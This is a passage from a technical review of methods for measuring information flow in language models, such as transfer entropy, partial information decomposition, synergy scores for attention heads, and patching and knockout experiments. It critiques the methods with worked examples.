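| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

The last row shows that the estimate can't be read as mutual information. If a model picks the right one of 13 equally likely answers 93.2% of the time, its last layer must contain at least 3.1 bits of information about the answer. This follows from Fano's inequality, on which Qian and colleagues based their lower bound. The estimate of 0.019 is over a hundred times too small, whether its unit is bits or nats. It may be so small because last-layer activations point in similar directions, which would reduce the spectral entropies even if small differences between the activations still identified the answer.

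The accuracies support part of the group's interpretation without relying on information estimates. From layer 10 to layer 12, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points on familiar sequences and fell by 7 on unfamiliar ones. Chang and colleagues also froze trained models and learned only a single scaling factor for each layer's contribution. The factors fitted to unfamiliar data gave the last layers less weight than those fitted to familiar data. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the adjustment raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from zero to 21.1%.

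The group then examined successive positions in news summaries instead of reasoning. Two models wrote 50 tokens for each article, and the target was the whole reference summary. The estimate rose as the summary grew, and at every step it was highest in the early to middle layers. The published curves include only every tenth token, so they would not show isolated peaks like those in the reasoning studies. The general rise may occur simply because, as a model writes more of its summary, its activations become more alike for articles on similar subjects, whose reference summaries are also similar.

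### Separating new steps from repeated ones

Reasoning models often repeat themselves, and a score for each position can't distinguish a new result from a restated one. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) divides the information that the current step and all earlier steps contain about the answer into four parts: what is available from either source (redundant), only from the earlier steps, only from the current step, and only from both together (synergistic). If the answer is 3x + 2y, and one step computes 3x and another computes 2y, their information about the answer is mostly synergistic because neither determines it alone. A step is repetitive if the redundant part clearly exceeds both the part available only from that step and the synergistic part.

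To make the answer a random variable, the group asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers but the same steps. They then used a separate language model to turn each step's text into a vector, sorted the vectors into ten clusters, and estimated the four parts by counting. The results describe the written reasoning, not the activations of the model that produced it.

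Fifty samples are too few for this, because the earlier steps, the current step and the answer can fall into 10 · 10 · 10 = 1,000 combinations. If all three were independent and the clusters equally common, estimates from counts would still average about 2.8 bits of shared information between the steps and the answer, out of a possible 3.3. Some of this would appear as synergy.

Even so, the method detected redundant steps better than the methods it was compared with. On solutions already labeled for redundancy, it was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for cosine similarity between steps and 48.4% for a measure of the information gained at each step.

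Halder and colleagues also found that solutions with more repetitive steps were longer, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 on GSM8K. But their index for a whole solution counts its repetitive steps, and long solutions usually have more steps of every kind. The same problem affects their fine-tuning experiment, in which a model trained on solutions with a lower index wrote shorter solutions. Dividing the index by the number of steps, or comparing solutions of equal length, would separate repetition from length.

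Changing the numbers in a problem could also fix the comparison between activations and answers, because the answer would then vary. A model could solve thousands of versions of one problem, and researchers could collect its activations at the end of each corresponding step. Each version would be one sample, and a probe tested on new versions could measure how much usable information each step adds.

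## Direction, redundancy and synergy across positions

Mutual information is symmetric, so if the activations at positions 10 and 11 share 3 bits, we can't tell from that whether the model moved information from one to the other. Physicists and neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of coupled systems, and have developed measures that account for time order and others that separate the information two sources provide jointly from what each provides alone. Several groups have recently applied these measures to language models.

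### Measures that use time order

Let X and Y be two series that run side by side, such as the activations in two layers, with token position as time. Time-delayed mutual information compares one series with the other a step later:

I( X(t−1) ; Y(t) )

Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, objected that time-delayed mutual information cannot distinguish information that two series exchange from information they share because of a common history or input. One of his tests simulated a chain of chaotic systems, each influencing only the next. At one coupling strength, the systems alternated regularly between two states. Neighbouring systems then shared 1 bit of information because the state of one reveals the state of the other, even though they exchanged no information.

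Schreiber's alternative, transfer entropy, conditions on the target's own past:

T(X → Y) = I( Y(t) ; past of X | past of Y )

Transfer entropy measures how much the past of X improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. For the alternating sites it is zero, since each site's own past determines its next state. Schreiber also analysed the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient. Delayed mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a range of scales. He warned, however, that both signals might be responding to some external trigger.

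James Massey introduced directed information in 1990 to analyse communication channels with feedback. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, gives the definition as

I(X → Y) = Σ(t) I( X(1), …, X(t) ; Y(t) | Y(1), …, Y(t−1) )

Each term includes the present value X(t), which transfer entropy leaves out. The sum never exceeds the ordinary mutual information between the two sequences, and the two are equal if and only if Y does not feed back into X.

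### The exclusive-or case

Exclusive or, written xor, gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they agree. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use it to argue that transfer entropy does not measure an amount of flow. In their example, X is a series of independent fair coin tosses. Y starts with a fair toss of its own and then follows the rule

Y(t) = X(t−1) xor Y(t−1)

Someone who knows only the past of Y cannot predict Y(t), because a fresh coin toss decides whether the bit flips. Someone who knows only the past of X cannot predict it either, because the bit that X may flip is unknown. Together, the two pasts determine Y(t):

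- I( Y(t) ; past of X ) = 0
- I( Y(t) ; past of Y ) = 0
- T(X → Y) = I( Y(t) ; past of X | past of Y ) = 1 bit

The bit is available only from the pasts of X and Y together. Transfer entropy attributes all of it to X, but I( Y(t) ; past of Y | past of X ) is also 1 bit, so it could equally be attributed to the past of Y.

In a second example, X and Y are both series of coin tosses, and a third series is defined by Z(t) = X(t−1) xor Y(t−1). The transfer entropy to Z is zero from both X and Y, although together they determine Z completely. Transfer entropy can therefore overstate flow in one system and miss an influence in another. Also conditioning on the other input series gives 1 bit from X and 1 bit from Y, although Z(t) contains only 1 bit.

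*Modes of Information Flow* (2018) separates intrinsic flow, which comes from the source's past alone, from shared and synergistic flow. Delayed mutual information combines intrinsic and shared flow, while transfer entropy combines intrinsic and synergistic flow. Whether synergy should count as flow is partly a matter of definition, and the definition in *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) includes it by design. For example, if someone sends an encrypted message over one wire and its random key over another, neither wire alone reveals anything about the message, and recovering it requires both.

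### Partial information decomposition

The four-way split that Halder and colleagues applied to reasoning steps has a general form, partial information decomposition. It divides what two sources, A and B, reveal about a target Y into a redundant part R, two unique parts U(A) and U(B), and a synergistic part S:

I(A, B; Y) = R + U(A) + U(B) + S

I(A; Y) = R + U(A)

I(B; Y) = R + U(B)

Subtracting the third line from the first gives I(A; Y | B) = U(A) + S. Conditioning on B removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic one. If A is the past of X and B is the past of Y, this quantity is the transfer entropy. In the first xor example, all of it is synergy.

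Three equations cannot fix four unknowns, so a definition has to supply one of the parts. A common choice is the minimum-mutual-information rule:

R = min( I(A; Y), I(B; Y) )

For xor, both terms are zero, so R, U(A) and U(B) are all zero and S is 1 bit. When A and B are independent fair bits and Y is the pair (A, B), the rule gives one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information. This result is strange because each source reveals only its own bit, so one would expect one unique bit from each.

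Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the minimum rule can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources. There are alternatives, but no definition can satisfy all the requirements behind them, because some contradict one another. The choice of definition can change the result considerably. Suppose Y is 1 only if two independent fair bits are both 1. Each bit alone shares 0.311 bits of information with Y, and the two together share 0.811, so the minimum rule gives a synergy of 0.5 bits. For the same example, Riedl and Rosas work through another measure, which counts only what one could disclose about Y without revealing anything about either bit separately, and it gives a synergy of 0.311 bits.

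### Following the parts over time

Integrated information decomposition, or ΦID, extends this scheme to two series that change over time. It splits the delayed mutual information between both series now and both series at the next step,

I( A(t), B(t) ; A(t+1), B(t+1) )

into 16 parts. Each part combines one of the four kinds of information at time t with one of the four at time t+1. Information that both series hold now but only one holds later, for example, goes from redundant to unique. The language-model studies use persistent redundancy, which is redundant at both times, and persistent synergy, which is synergistic at both times.

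Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, set out the calculation under the minimum rule. Write J(P → Q) for the mutual information between P now and Q at the next step. Persistent redundancy is the smallest of J(A → A), J(A → B), J(B → A) and J(B → B). Working through their equations for persistent synergy gives

J(AB → AB) − max( J(AB → A), J(AB → B) )

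− [ J(A → AB) − max( J(A → A), J(A → B) ) ]

− [ J(B → AB) − max( J(B → A), J(B → B) ) ]

+ min( J(A → AB), J(B → AB) ) − max( min( J(A → A), J(B → A) ), min( J(A → B), J(B → B) ) )

The rule's trouble with independent bits now becomes worse. Let A and B be two independent fair bits that never change. Nothing ever combines them, and each shares one bit with its own next value and none with the other's. The four lines of the formula come to (2 − 1) − (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) + (1 − 0) = 2 bits of persistent synergy. (Some of the other 15 parts are negative, so the total remains 2 bits.)

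The same happens with any two independent series. If A shares a bits with its own next value and B shares b bits with its own, their persistent synergy is 2 · min(a, b). If A and B are exact copies, their persistent synergy is zero and all the information is persistent redundancy. Two series can therefore have a high synergy score just because each changes slowly and they share little information.

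### Lossless activations leave nothing to transfer

These measures are trivial for whole activations, because an activation determines its prefix with near certainty. Let X and Y be the activations in any two layers above the embeddings. The past of Y determines all the earlier tokens, and therefore the past of X, so the transfer entropy between them is zero in both directions. It is zero even from layer 2 to layer 3, although layer 3 receives its entire input from layer 2.

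Directed information includes the present value of X, so it is not zero, but it is no more useful. Once the past of Y is known, only the current token x(t) is uncertain, and X(t) and Y(t) both determine it. Each term in the sum is therefore the entropy of x(t) given the earlier tokens, and the terms add up to the entropy of the whole text. So the directed information from layer 3 to layer 9 equals that from layer 9 to layer 3.

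A decomposition is also uninformative when activations are lossless. Two such activations at the same position carry exactly the same information about any target, so all of it is redundant and their synergy is zero. Any transfer or synergy that a study finds between lossless activations must come from how it simplifies them.

### Activations in one layer share inputs

When a model reads a fixed text, activations at two positions in the same layer can predict each other without either affecting the other, even if the activations are simplified. The network computes h(t, l) from activations in layer l−1 at positions up to t, so overwriting h(t−1, l) with random numbers would not change h(t, l). If the two activations predict each other, it is because the layer below feeds both.

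Schreiber suggests conditioning on a common driver when it is known. Here the driver is the layer below, which determines h(t, l) completely, so conditioning on it leaves nothing to measure. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) treats transfer entropy as a measure of information transfer only if the source is one of the target's direct causes. Earlier positions in the layer below are direct causes of h(t, l), but earlier positions in the same layer are not.

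During generation, h(t−1, l) can affect h(t, l), but only through the narrow channel of the sampled token.

Accurate prediction also makes information appear to pass between positions. Cagnetta and Acevedo calculated how much different parts of the text contributed to each layer-5 activation in a small transformer on artificial data. At position 14, the next pair of tokens, still unseen, accounted for 37% of the activation, compared with 9% for the pair just completed. At position 30, the figures were 51% and 8%. The activation at one position therefore resembles later activations, which are computed after the actual tokens have appeared, even if no later position attends to it.

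### What coarse-graining rescues

Transfer entropy can be nonzero when simpler codes replace the activations, because a code's past values no longer determine the whole prefix. But its value then depends on what information the target's code leaves out.

Suppose a text repeats two random bits, a and b, as a, b, a, b and so on. Let the code for one layer keep only the current token, Y(t) = x(t), and let the code for another keep only the previous one, X(t) = x(t−1). With one step of history, the transfer entropy is

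T(X → Y) = I( x(t) ; x(t−2) | x(t−1) ) = 1 bit

since x(t) repeats x(t−2). Yet Y could be the embedding layer, which gets each token directly from the text and receives nothing from any other layer. With two steps of history for Y, the transfer entropy falls to zero.

Transfer entropy also depends on how finely the activations are discretized. Schreiber notes that as the bins shrink, it approaches a fixed value for noisy systems but diverges if one continuous system drives another deterministically. Transformers compute their activations deterministically, so there is no natural resolution. Schreiber recommends either fixing a resolution for the whole study or reporting how the result changes with it.

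Coarse-graining therefore lets researchers ask which simplified features help predict which others, and whether two features predict something only together. The answers describe statistical relationships in the model's activity, but do not establish that one activation affected another.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied ΦID to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families. Their method has five steps:

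1. Give the model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that range from correcting grammar to writing about emotions, and let it generate 100 tokens for each.
2. At each generated token, record the length (L2 norm) of the vector that each attention head produces. This turns every head into a series of 100 numbers per prompt.
3. For each pair of heads, estimate persistent synergy and persistent redundancy from one token to the next, and average the results over prompts.
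4. Average the scores for each head over all its partners.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, then subtract one rank from the other.

DeepSeek V2 Lite is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. For this model, the group used the experts' outputs in place of attention heads.

In each model, the heads or experts with the highest synergy-redundancy rank were concentrated in the middle layers, and those with the lowest rank in the early and late layers. The group calls the middle region a synergistic core and compares this pattern to one in the human brain, where an earlier study using the same method found more redundancy in sensory and motor areas and more synergy in areas linked to complex thought. When the group treated the pairwise scores as networks, the synergy network had short paths between all its parts, while the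 redundancy network split into clusters, as in the brain study.

The group examined training checkpoints of Pythia-1B to find out whether the pattern comes from the architecture alone. Synergy rank had no clear relation to depth in the earliest checkpoints, and the peak in the middle layers emerged gradually during training.

The group then disabled heads in order of rank and measured how much the next-token distributions of the original and altered models differed on the same text. In all four models tested, disabling the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than disabling heads in random order. In another experiment, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on competition maths problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic quarter and least when it affected the most redundant quarter.

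In a final experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs for each. Under reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy. The effect size (Hedges' g) was about 1.4 relative to the random half and 5.0 relative to the redundant half. Under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, the three choices did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which depends on synergy, while supervised training promotes memorisation, which any part of the network can support.

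Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. A value of 5 means the gap was large compared with the variation between runs, but it could still be only a few percentage points if the runs were very consistent. The researchers also reported each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on the test problems. This inflates every group's accuracy, though not necessarily the differences between groups.

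### What the synergy score may be measuring

A rank is relative, so it doesn't show how much synergy a model has. Some heads will rank highest even if every pair in the model is mostly redundant. The group also rescales each model's ranks to the same range before comparing models. The ranks therefore show where the relatively synergistic heads are, but they don't support the statement that synergy dominates the middle layers.

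Vector length is a crude summary of a head's output, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The vectors (3, 4), (−3, −4) and (5, 0) all have length 5, but they could affect later layers in entirely different ways. A head that copies "Paris" in one context and "Rome" in another might produce the same length both times. Length may largely reflect whether a head is active, since a head that attends mainly to the start marker adds almost nothing to the current column. If so, the synergy is between heads' levels of activity, which need not involve combining content.

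All heads also respond to the same text, so a comma or the start of a new sentence can change the output of many heads at once and make them look redundant even if they exchange no information. A one-token delay does not match how heads influence each other. A head in layer 3 affects a head in layer 10 at the same position, with no delay, while a head in layer 10 can affect a head in layer 3 at the next position only through the sampled token.

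A more specific concern is that, if the analysis used the minimum rule, two heads whose activity changes slowly and independently would receive a high synergy score. (The study prints a related formula for redundancy, but Riedl and Rosas state that it used the minimum rule, and Rosas is an author of both papers. The printed formula also gives one bit of redundancy when the sources are two independent bits and the target is their pair.) Middle-layer heads might respond to lasting features such as the topic, while early heads respond to individual tokens. That could produce the same peak even if no two heads worked together. The peak could also emerge during training as heads learn to follow such features, so the Pythia result does not rule out this explanation.

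A simple control would pair one head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt. This would preserve how slowly each head changes but remove any interaction between them. If the middle layers still scored highest for synergy, the score would mostly reflect this persistence. The study does not report such a control.

The analysis also covers only pairs of heads. If a target depends on the xor of three independent bits, any two of them carry no information about it, so a pairwise analysis misses the dependence. A full decomposition is impractical for large groups because the number of parts grows extremely fast, and according to Riedl and Rosas, it becomes intractable with six or more sources.

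### Synergy or depth?

Disabling and retraining heads are direct interventions on the model, so their results hold whatever the synergy score measures. They show that high-scoring heads matter more to these models than low-scoring ones. But the scores depend strongly on depth, and middle layers could be important for other reasons. If so, any ranking that favoured those layers might select equally important heads.

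Neither the comparison with random heads nor the one with redundant heads rules this out, because random heads come from every depth and most redundant heads are in early or late layers. A better test would compare high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer. If the high-scoring heads still mattered more, the score would tell us something about a head's importance that depth does not. For the training experiment, a useful comparison would be a ranking based only on distance from the middle layer.

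Zhang and colleagues add evidence about the middle layers but do not resolve this question. They also used the lengths of head outputs, a one-token delay and the minimum rule, and computed mutual information with a formula that assumes Gaussian data. Their series came from only ten school maths problems, though each answer could be up to 2,048 tokens long. They called persistent synergy "composition" and persistent redundancy "preservation", and subtracted one score from the other without ranking them first.

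In Qwen3-8B, the heads with the highest difference were again in the middle layers, but in Qwen3-4B they were in the early to middle layers. When Zhang and colleagues used MLP outputs instead of attention heads, composition increased gradually with depth and was strongest in the later intermediate layers. They conclude that composition is concentrated away from the earliest and latest layers, which is a weaker claim than saying it peaks in the middle.

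They also looked for abstract rules without using ΦID. The sequences "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same pattern but share no words. The group trained classifiers on one set of words to recognise such patterns from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested them on another set. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, where the last visible word was also harder to identify. Abstract patterns therefore seem easier to read from the middle layers, whether or not the heads there are synergistic.

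In one intervention directly relevant to transmission between positions, the group skipped a layer while the model processed the prompt, then restored it and let the model generate its answer as usual. Skipping a middle layer caused the largest changes in later computation. The layer was working normally during generation, so the changes must have come from its missing output at the prompt positions, perhaps partly through differences in the generated tokens. Measuring delayed mutual information between the prompt and the answer could not have established this causal effect.

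Zhang and colleagues also removed attention heads from Gemma 3 12B one after another. Accuracy on school maths problems fell fastest when they removed the most composition-oriented heads first, more slowly when they removed heads in random order, and slowest when they removed the most preservation-oriented heads first. They left the first and last layers intact, which removes the most obvious effect of depth. But the remaining heads still differ in depth, so this result has the same weakness as the earlier one.

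### Negative terms for three heads

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, went beyond pairs and calculated a term for groups of three heads in the same layer:

Δ = H(A, B) + H(A, C) + H(B, C) − H(A) − H(B) − H(C) − H(A, B, C)

The term is positive when synergy outweighs redundancy and negative when redundancy outweighs synergy. For example, it is 1 bit if A and B are independent fair bits and C is their xor, and −1 bit if all three are copies of the same fair bit.

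Bouchaffra ran 500 school maths problems through GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, and coded each head as the sequence of tokens that received the most attention. Every three-head term was negative, including those in the first layer of GPT-2 and BERT. Bouchaffra concludes that groups of heads in early layers are redundant. This seems to agree with the synergistic-core study, where early layers were also redundant.

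The sample size offers another explanation. In BERT, nearly every pair of heads shared 6.215 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest estimated entropy a code can have with 500 samples. Almost every problem seems to have given each head a unique code, so any head's code identified the problem and therefore every other head's code. All the heads would then look completely redundant, whatever they do.

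The GPT-2 result fits the same explanation. Suppose heads 0 and 2 have unique codes for every problem, with an entropy of 6.215 nats, while head 1 repeats some codes and has an entropy of 5.403. Any combination of heads that includes head 0 or head 2 also has an entropy of 6.215. The three-head term is then

3 · 6.215 − (6.215 + 5.403 + 6.215) − 6.215 = −5.403

which matches the published value of about −5.403. The term merely restates the entropy of head 1. Simpler codes or many more problems would be needed to find out whether the heads are redundant. BERT also reads text in both directions, so its results would not directly apply to autoregressive models.

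Bouchaffra also used the entropies to score heads for removal. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When fewer than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. The score uses only single heads and pairs, so this result does not depend on the three-head terms.

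### Standards for claims about synergy

Riedl and Rosas argue that information decomposition gives a precise meaning to loose claims that a system is more than the sum of its parts. In their view, a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They cite the synergistic core as a main example and describe it as causally necessary for abilities that require integration.

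They answer the objection that simpler measures would be enough by pointing out that those measures mix redundancy with synergy. The xor example supports them, since no measure of single sources could find its one bit. But whether a particular estimate has found genuine synergy is a separate question, and the reporting guidelines in the same paper are demanding. They ask researchers to:

- compare estimates with shuffled data that preserve the time structure within blocks
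- check that shared inputs, slow change within each series and small samples do not explain the result
- use at least one other time delay and a second definition of redundancy
- confirm that the method gives the right answer on simple cases such as xor and copying

Riedl and Rosas also warn that differences in the entropy of the sources can look like differences in synergy, and that errors accumulate because synergy is calculated by subtracting several estimates. For rankings of attention heads, they call for a comparison with shuffled data, and for ablation before making causal claims. The synergistic-core study includes ablations and finds a similar pattern for heads and experts, but it does not report results for shuffled data, another delay or a second definition of redundancy. By Riedl and Rosas's standards, the study gives stronger evidence that the high-scoring heads are important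 than that synergy makes them important.

One pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, which may limit how many sources the model can combine at once. The same paper suggests that writing out intermediate steps turns one difficult combination into a series of simpler lookups. If so, reasoning models should show less synergy per pass than ordinary models, and extra reasoning should help least on tasks that are hard to divide into steps. Neither prediction has been tested, and a fair test would need a score that separates synergy from persistence.

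### Directed information between tokens

Bai proposes directed information as the basis for a general theory of language models. The theory treats a model as a communication channel with memory, whose output returns as input. Bai defines the directed information from a prompt S to a generated text U as

I(S → U) = Σ(i) I( S ; U(i) | earlier generated tokens )

From this come several theoretical quantities. One is the smallest amount of directed information with which a model can stay within a given distance of human text. Another is the smallest amount with which it can reach a given average reward in later training. For a single output, Bai tracks the information token by token:

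log[ P( U(i) | prompt, earlier generated tokens ) / P( U(i) | earlier generated tokens ) ]

A positive value means the prompt made the token more likely. Bai proves that the running total of these values never decreases on average as generation continues.

The whole prompt is fixed before generation starts, so the generated text cannot affect it. By the chain rule, the sum in this definition therefore equals the ordinary mutual information I(S; U). Directed information would differ from mutual information in a conversation, where the model's reply affects what the user writes next. It could then separate the user's influence on the model from the model's influence on the user.

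Bai names neural estimators that could measure directed information and transfer entropy, but reports no values for any language model. The token-by-token quantity might be the easiest to approximate, by comparing a model's probabilities with and without the prompt. However, the model's prediction without a prompt is only a substitute for its average prediction over all possible prompts. These quantities also concern tokens, so they would not show which activations carry the information. Bai accepts that directed information measures how well one sequence predicts another, not how intervening on the first would change the second.

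## Testing information flow by intervention

Observing a model as it runs normally cannot separate three claims about an activation:

1. It holds information about something, such as a name in the text.
2. A later activation depends on it statistically.
3. The model uses it, so changing the activation would change what the model computes later.

A small causal graph shows how the first two can be true without the third. Let N be a name in the prompt, equally likely to be "Mary" or "Anna". Attention copies the name to position A and, separately, to a later position B, from which the model predicts the next word:

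A ← N → B → output

Position A holds one bit of information about the name and shares one bit with B. But no arrow leads from A to B, so overwriting A changes neither B nor the output. If the name had reached B through A instead (N → A → B → output), overwriting A with "Anna" would change the output. Every observed value would be the same in both graphs, so distinguishing them requires an intervention.

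### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". It measured the logit difference, which is the score for the correct name minus the score for the other name, before the softmax. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

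They traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which work in three main stages:

- At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
- At the final "to", S-inhibition heads copy this record from the second "John" and use it to steer other heads away from that name.
- Also at "to", name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

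### Knockout, patching and path patching

Attention knockout blocks a link between two positions. To test the link from "Mary" to "to", the experimenter sets the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. The experimenter usually does this in every head over several neighbouring layers, then compares the model's prediction with the original.

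Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a changed prompt:

1. Run the original prompt and a changed one with the same number of tokens, for example with three different names.
2. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its counterpart from the changed prompt.
3. Let the model recompute everything that depends on that activation, and measure the change in the logit difference.

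This gives the total effect of the activation by all routes. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates one route. To test whether an S-inhibition head directly affects what a name mover looks for, it takes five steps:

1. Record the activations for both prompts.
2. Prepare a new run on the original prompt in which the S-inhibition head has its output from the changed prompt and all other heads are frozen at their original outputs.
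3. Carry out this run, recomputing only the MLPs and rescaling steps.
4. Save the query vector that the name mover would compute in this run.
5. Run the original prompt once more with only that query replaced, and let everything after it recompute.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | The blocked links, the receiver's other attention weights, and everything after them | The sender's activation, and any copies of its information already at other positions |
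| Activation patching | One activation and everything that depends on it | Activations at earlier positions and in earlier layers |
| Path patching | The receiver's input and everything after it | All other heads between the sender and the receiver |

Wang and colleagues used path patching to identify three name movers and four S-inhibition heads. They then used patching to find out which information the S-inhibition heads pass on. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the names but reversed the information about where the repeated name, "John", first appeared, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The model therefore relies more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself.

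A knockout alone can't show which information at the blocked positions mattered. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) blocked one head's attention to earlier mentions of a competing answer, which removed the head's entire effect in the median case. The paper notes that this doesn't show that the answer's identity mattered.

### Information-flow graphs from 2023

In 2023, two participants in a summer training programme tested links between all pairs of positions in an indirect-object sentence and drew the ten strongest as a graph. From the mechanism that Wang's group had described, they expected five links in GPT-2 Small:

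- "Mary" to "to"
- the first "John" to "went"
- "went" to the second "John"
- the first "John" to the second "John"
- the second "John" to "to"

The two links through "went" are there because one head copies "John" onto the following word, where another head can find it later.

When measured by knockout, four of the five links were among the ten strongest. Cutting the fifth, between the two "John" positions, changed the logit difference by only 0.1. Cutting the link from the first "John" to "to" made the right answer more likely, probably because name movers also copy some of the wrong name.

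Other links made little sense, such as those from "When" and "Mary" to "and", and from "and" to both occurrences of "John". The pair suspected that blocking these links damaged the model more generally. Only two tokens come before "and", so blocking either one removes much of its context. Their version of knockout set attention weights to zero after the softmax, so the weights no longer added up to one. Blocking the link before the softmax avoids this, but increases the weights on all other positions.

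They also patched single links, replacing the information one position received from another with the corresponding information from the prompt "When Felix and Sarah went to the store, Diego gave a book to". The odd links from "When" to "and" and from "and" to "John" disappeared. The link from "When" had to disappear, because the first token is the same in both prompts and so has identical activations. The activation at "and" changed, but it still came from an ordinary sentence with the same structure. Patching therefore tests only the information that differs between the prompts, and would not detect any use of the information they share.

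With patching, each name had a link to itself, as expected when a position's own content changes. More oddly, a link out of "gave" became a link into it.

### Factual recall and information flow routes

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied knockout to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts per model and blocked the last position's attention over windows of nine layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five layers in GPT-J.

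Blocking attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that early MLPs gather facts about the subject at its last token, and that the last position first receives the relation ("is owned by") and then retrieves the matching fact from that token.

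Later work found similarities and differences in other models. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found that blocking the flow from the subject to the last token caused a similar drop in Mamba models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the last subject token in Qwen-based models.

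Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoided interventions altogether. They split each activation y into the vectors that add up to it, such as the contribution of one head from one earlier position, and scored each vector z by

proximity = max( ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0 )

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. Dividing by the total over all vectors gives each one's share. Starting at the final prediction, the method keeps the links whose share exceeds a threshold and traces them back through the network.

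The resulting graphs for the indirect-object task contained most of the heads that Wang's group had found, along with others that seem to be active on any text. The method took five seconds for 50 sentences, compared with eight minutes for an automated patching method. But a vector can make up a large share of an activation without affecting the prediction, so the shares don't show what the model uses.

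Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching depends too much on the changed prompt. In one task, a model is given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and must continue with a number above 41. With "01" as the changed start year, the heads that compare numbers looked just as important as in the original, because the model still had to choose a later year. They became less important only when the changed year was "00".

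### Information that later positions pass on

Blocking a link doesn't remove information that has already reached the receiver by another route. Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and they blocked links in several layers at once to reduce it. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much information can remain at other positions. Their prompts gave a set of facts followed by updates. For example, a character's creator was first Mike Mignola and later Andrew Stanton. The model then had to answer a question about the original facts, such as who employed the original creator.

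Hiding the outdated record from the question reduced accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points. The positions after the record had still been computed with the record in view. When Zhou and colleagues recomputed those positions with the record hidden, accuracy fell much further:

| Model | Full access | Record hidden | Later positions also recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
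| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% |

Token positions stayed the same in this comparison, so the loss came from the changed content. In these prompts, blocking only the direct link would have missed most of the model's dependence on the record. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which removes reasoning steps by blocking attention to them, explicitly excludes this kind of effect on later steps.

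In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested how far such information can travel. They limited five models to a rolling cache of keys and values for the most recent 512 positions. Each layer can then pass information forward by at most 511 positions, but successive layers can pass it further. The prompt stated a secret code, continued with filler text and ended with a question about the code. The models chose among four codes, so chance accuracy was 25%. In a control condition, the models recomputed the last 512 tokens from scratch, which removed any trace of earlier text.

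When the code was just outside the window but still accessible at the last step, all five models answered perfectly with the rolling cache, compared with an average of 24.4% in the control condition. Accuracy further outside the window varied widely:

| Model | Code 2 positions outside | Code 10 positions outside, longer definition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | near chance |
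| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% |

At these short distances, the code was still in the cache while the model processed at least the start of the roughly ten-token question. The model could have retrieved the code then and carried it forward just a few positions.

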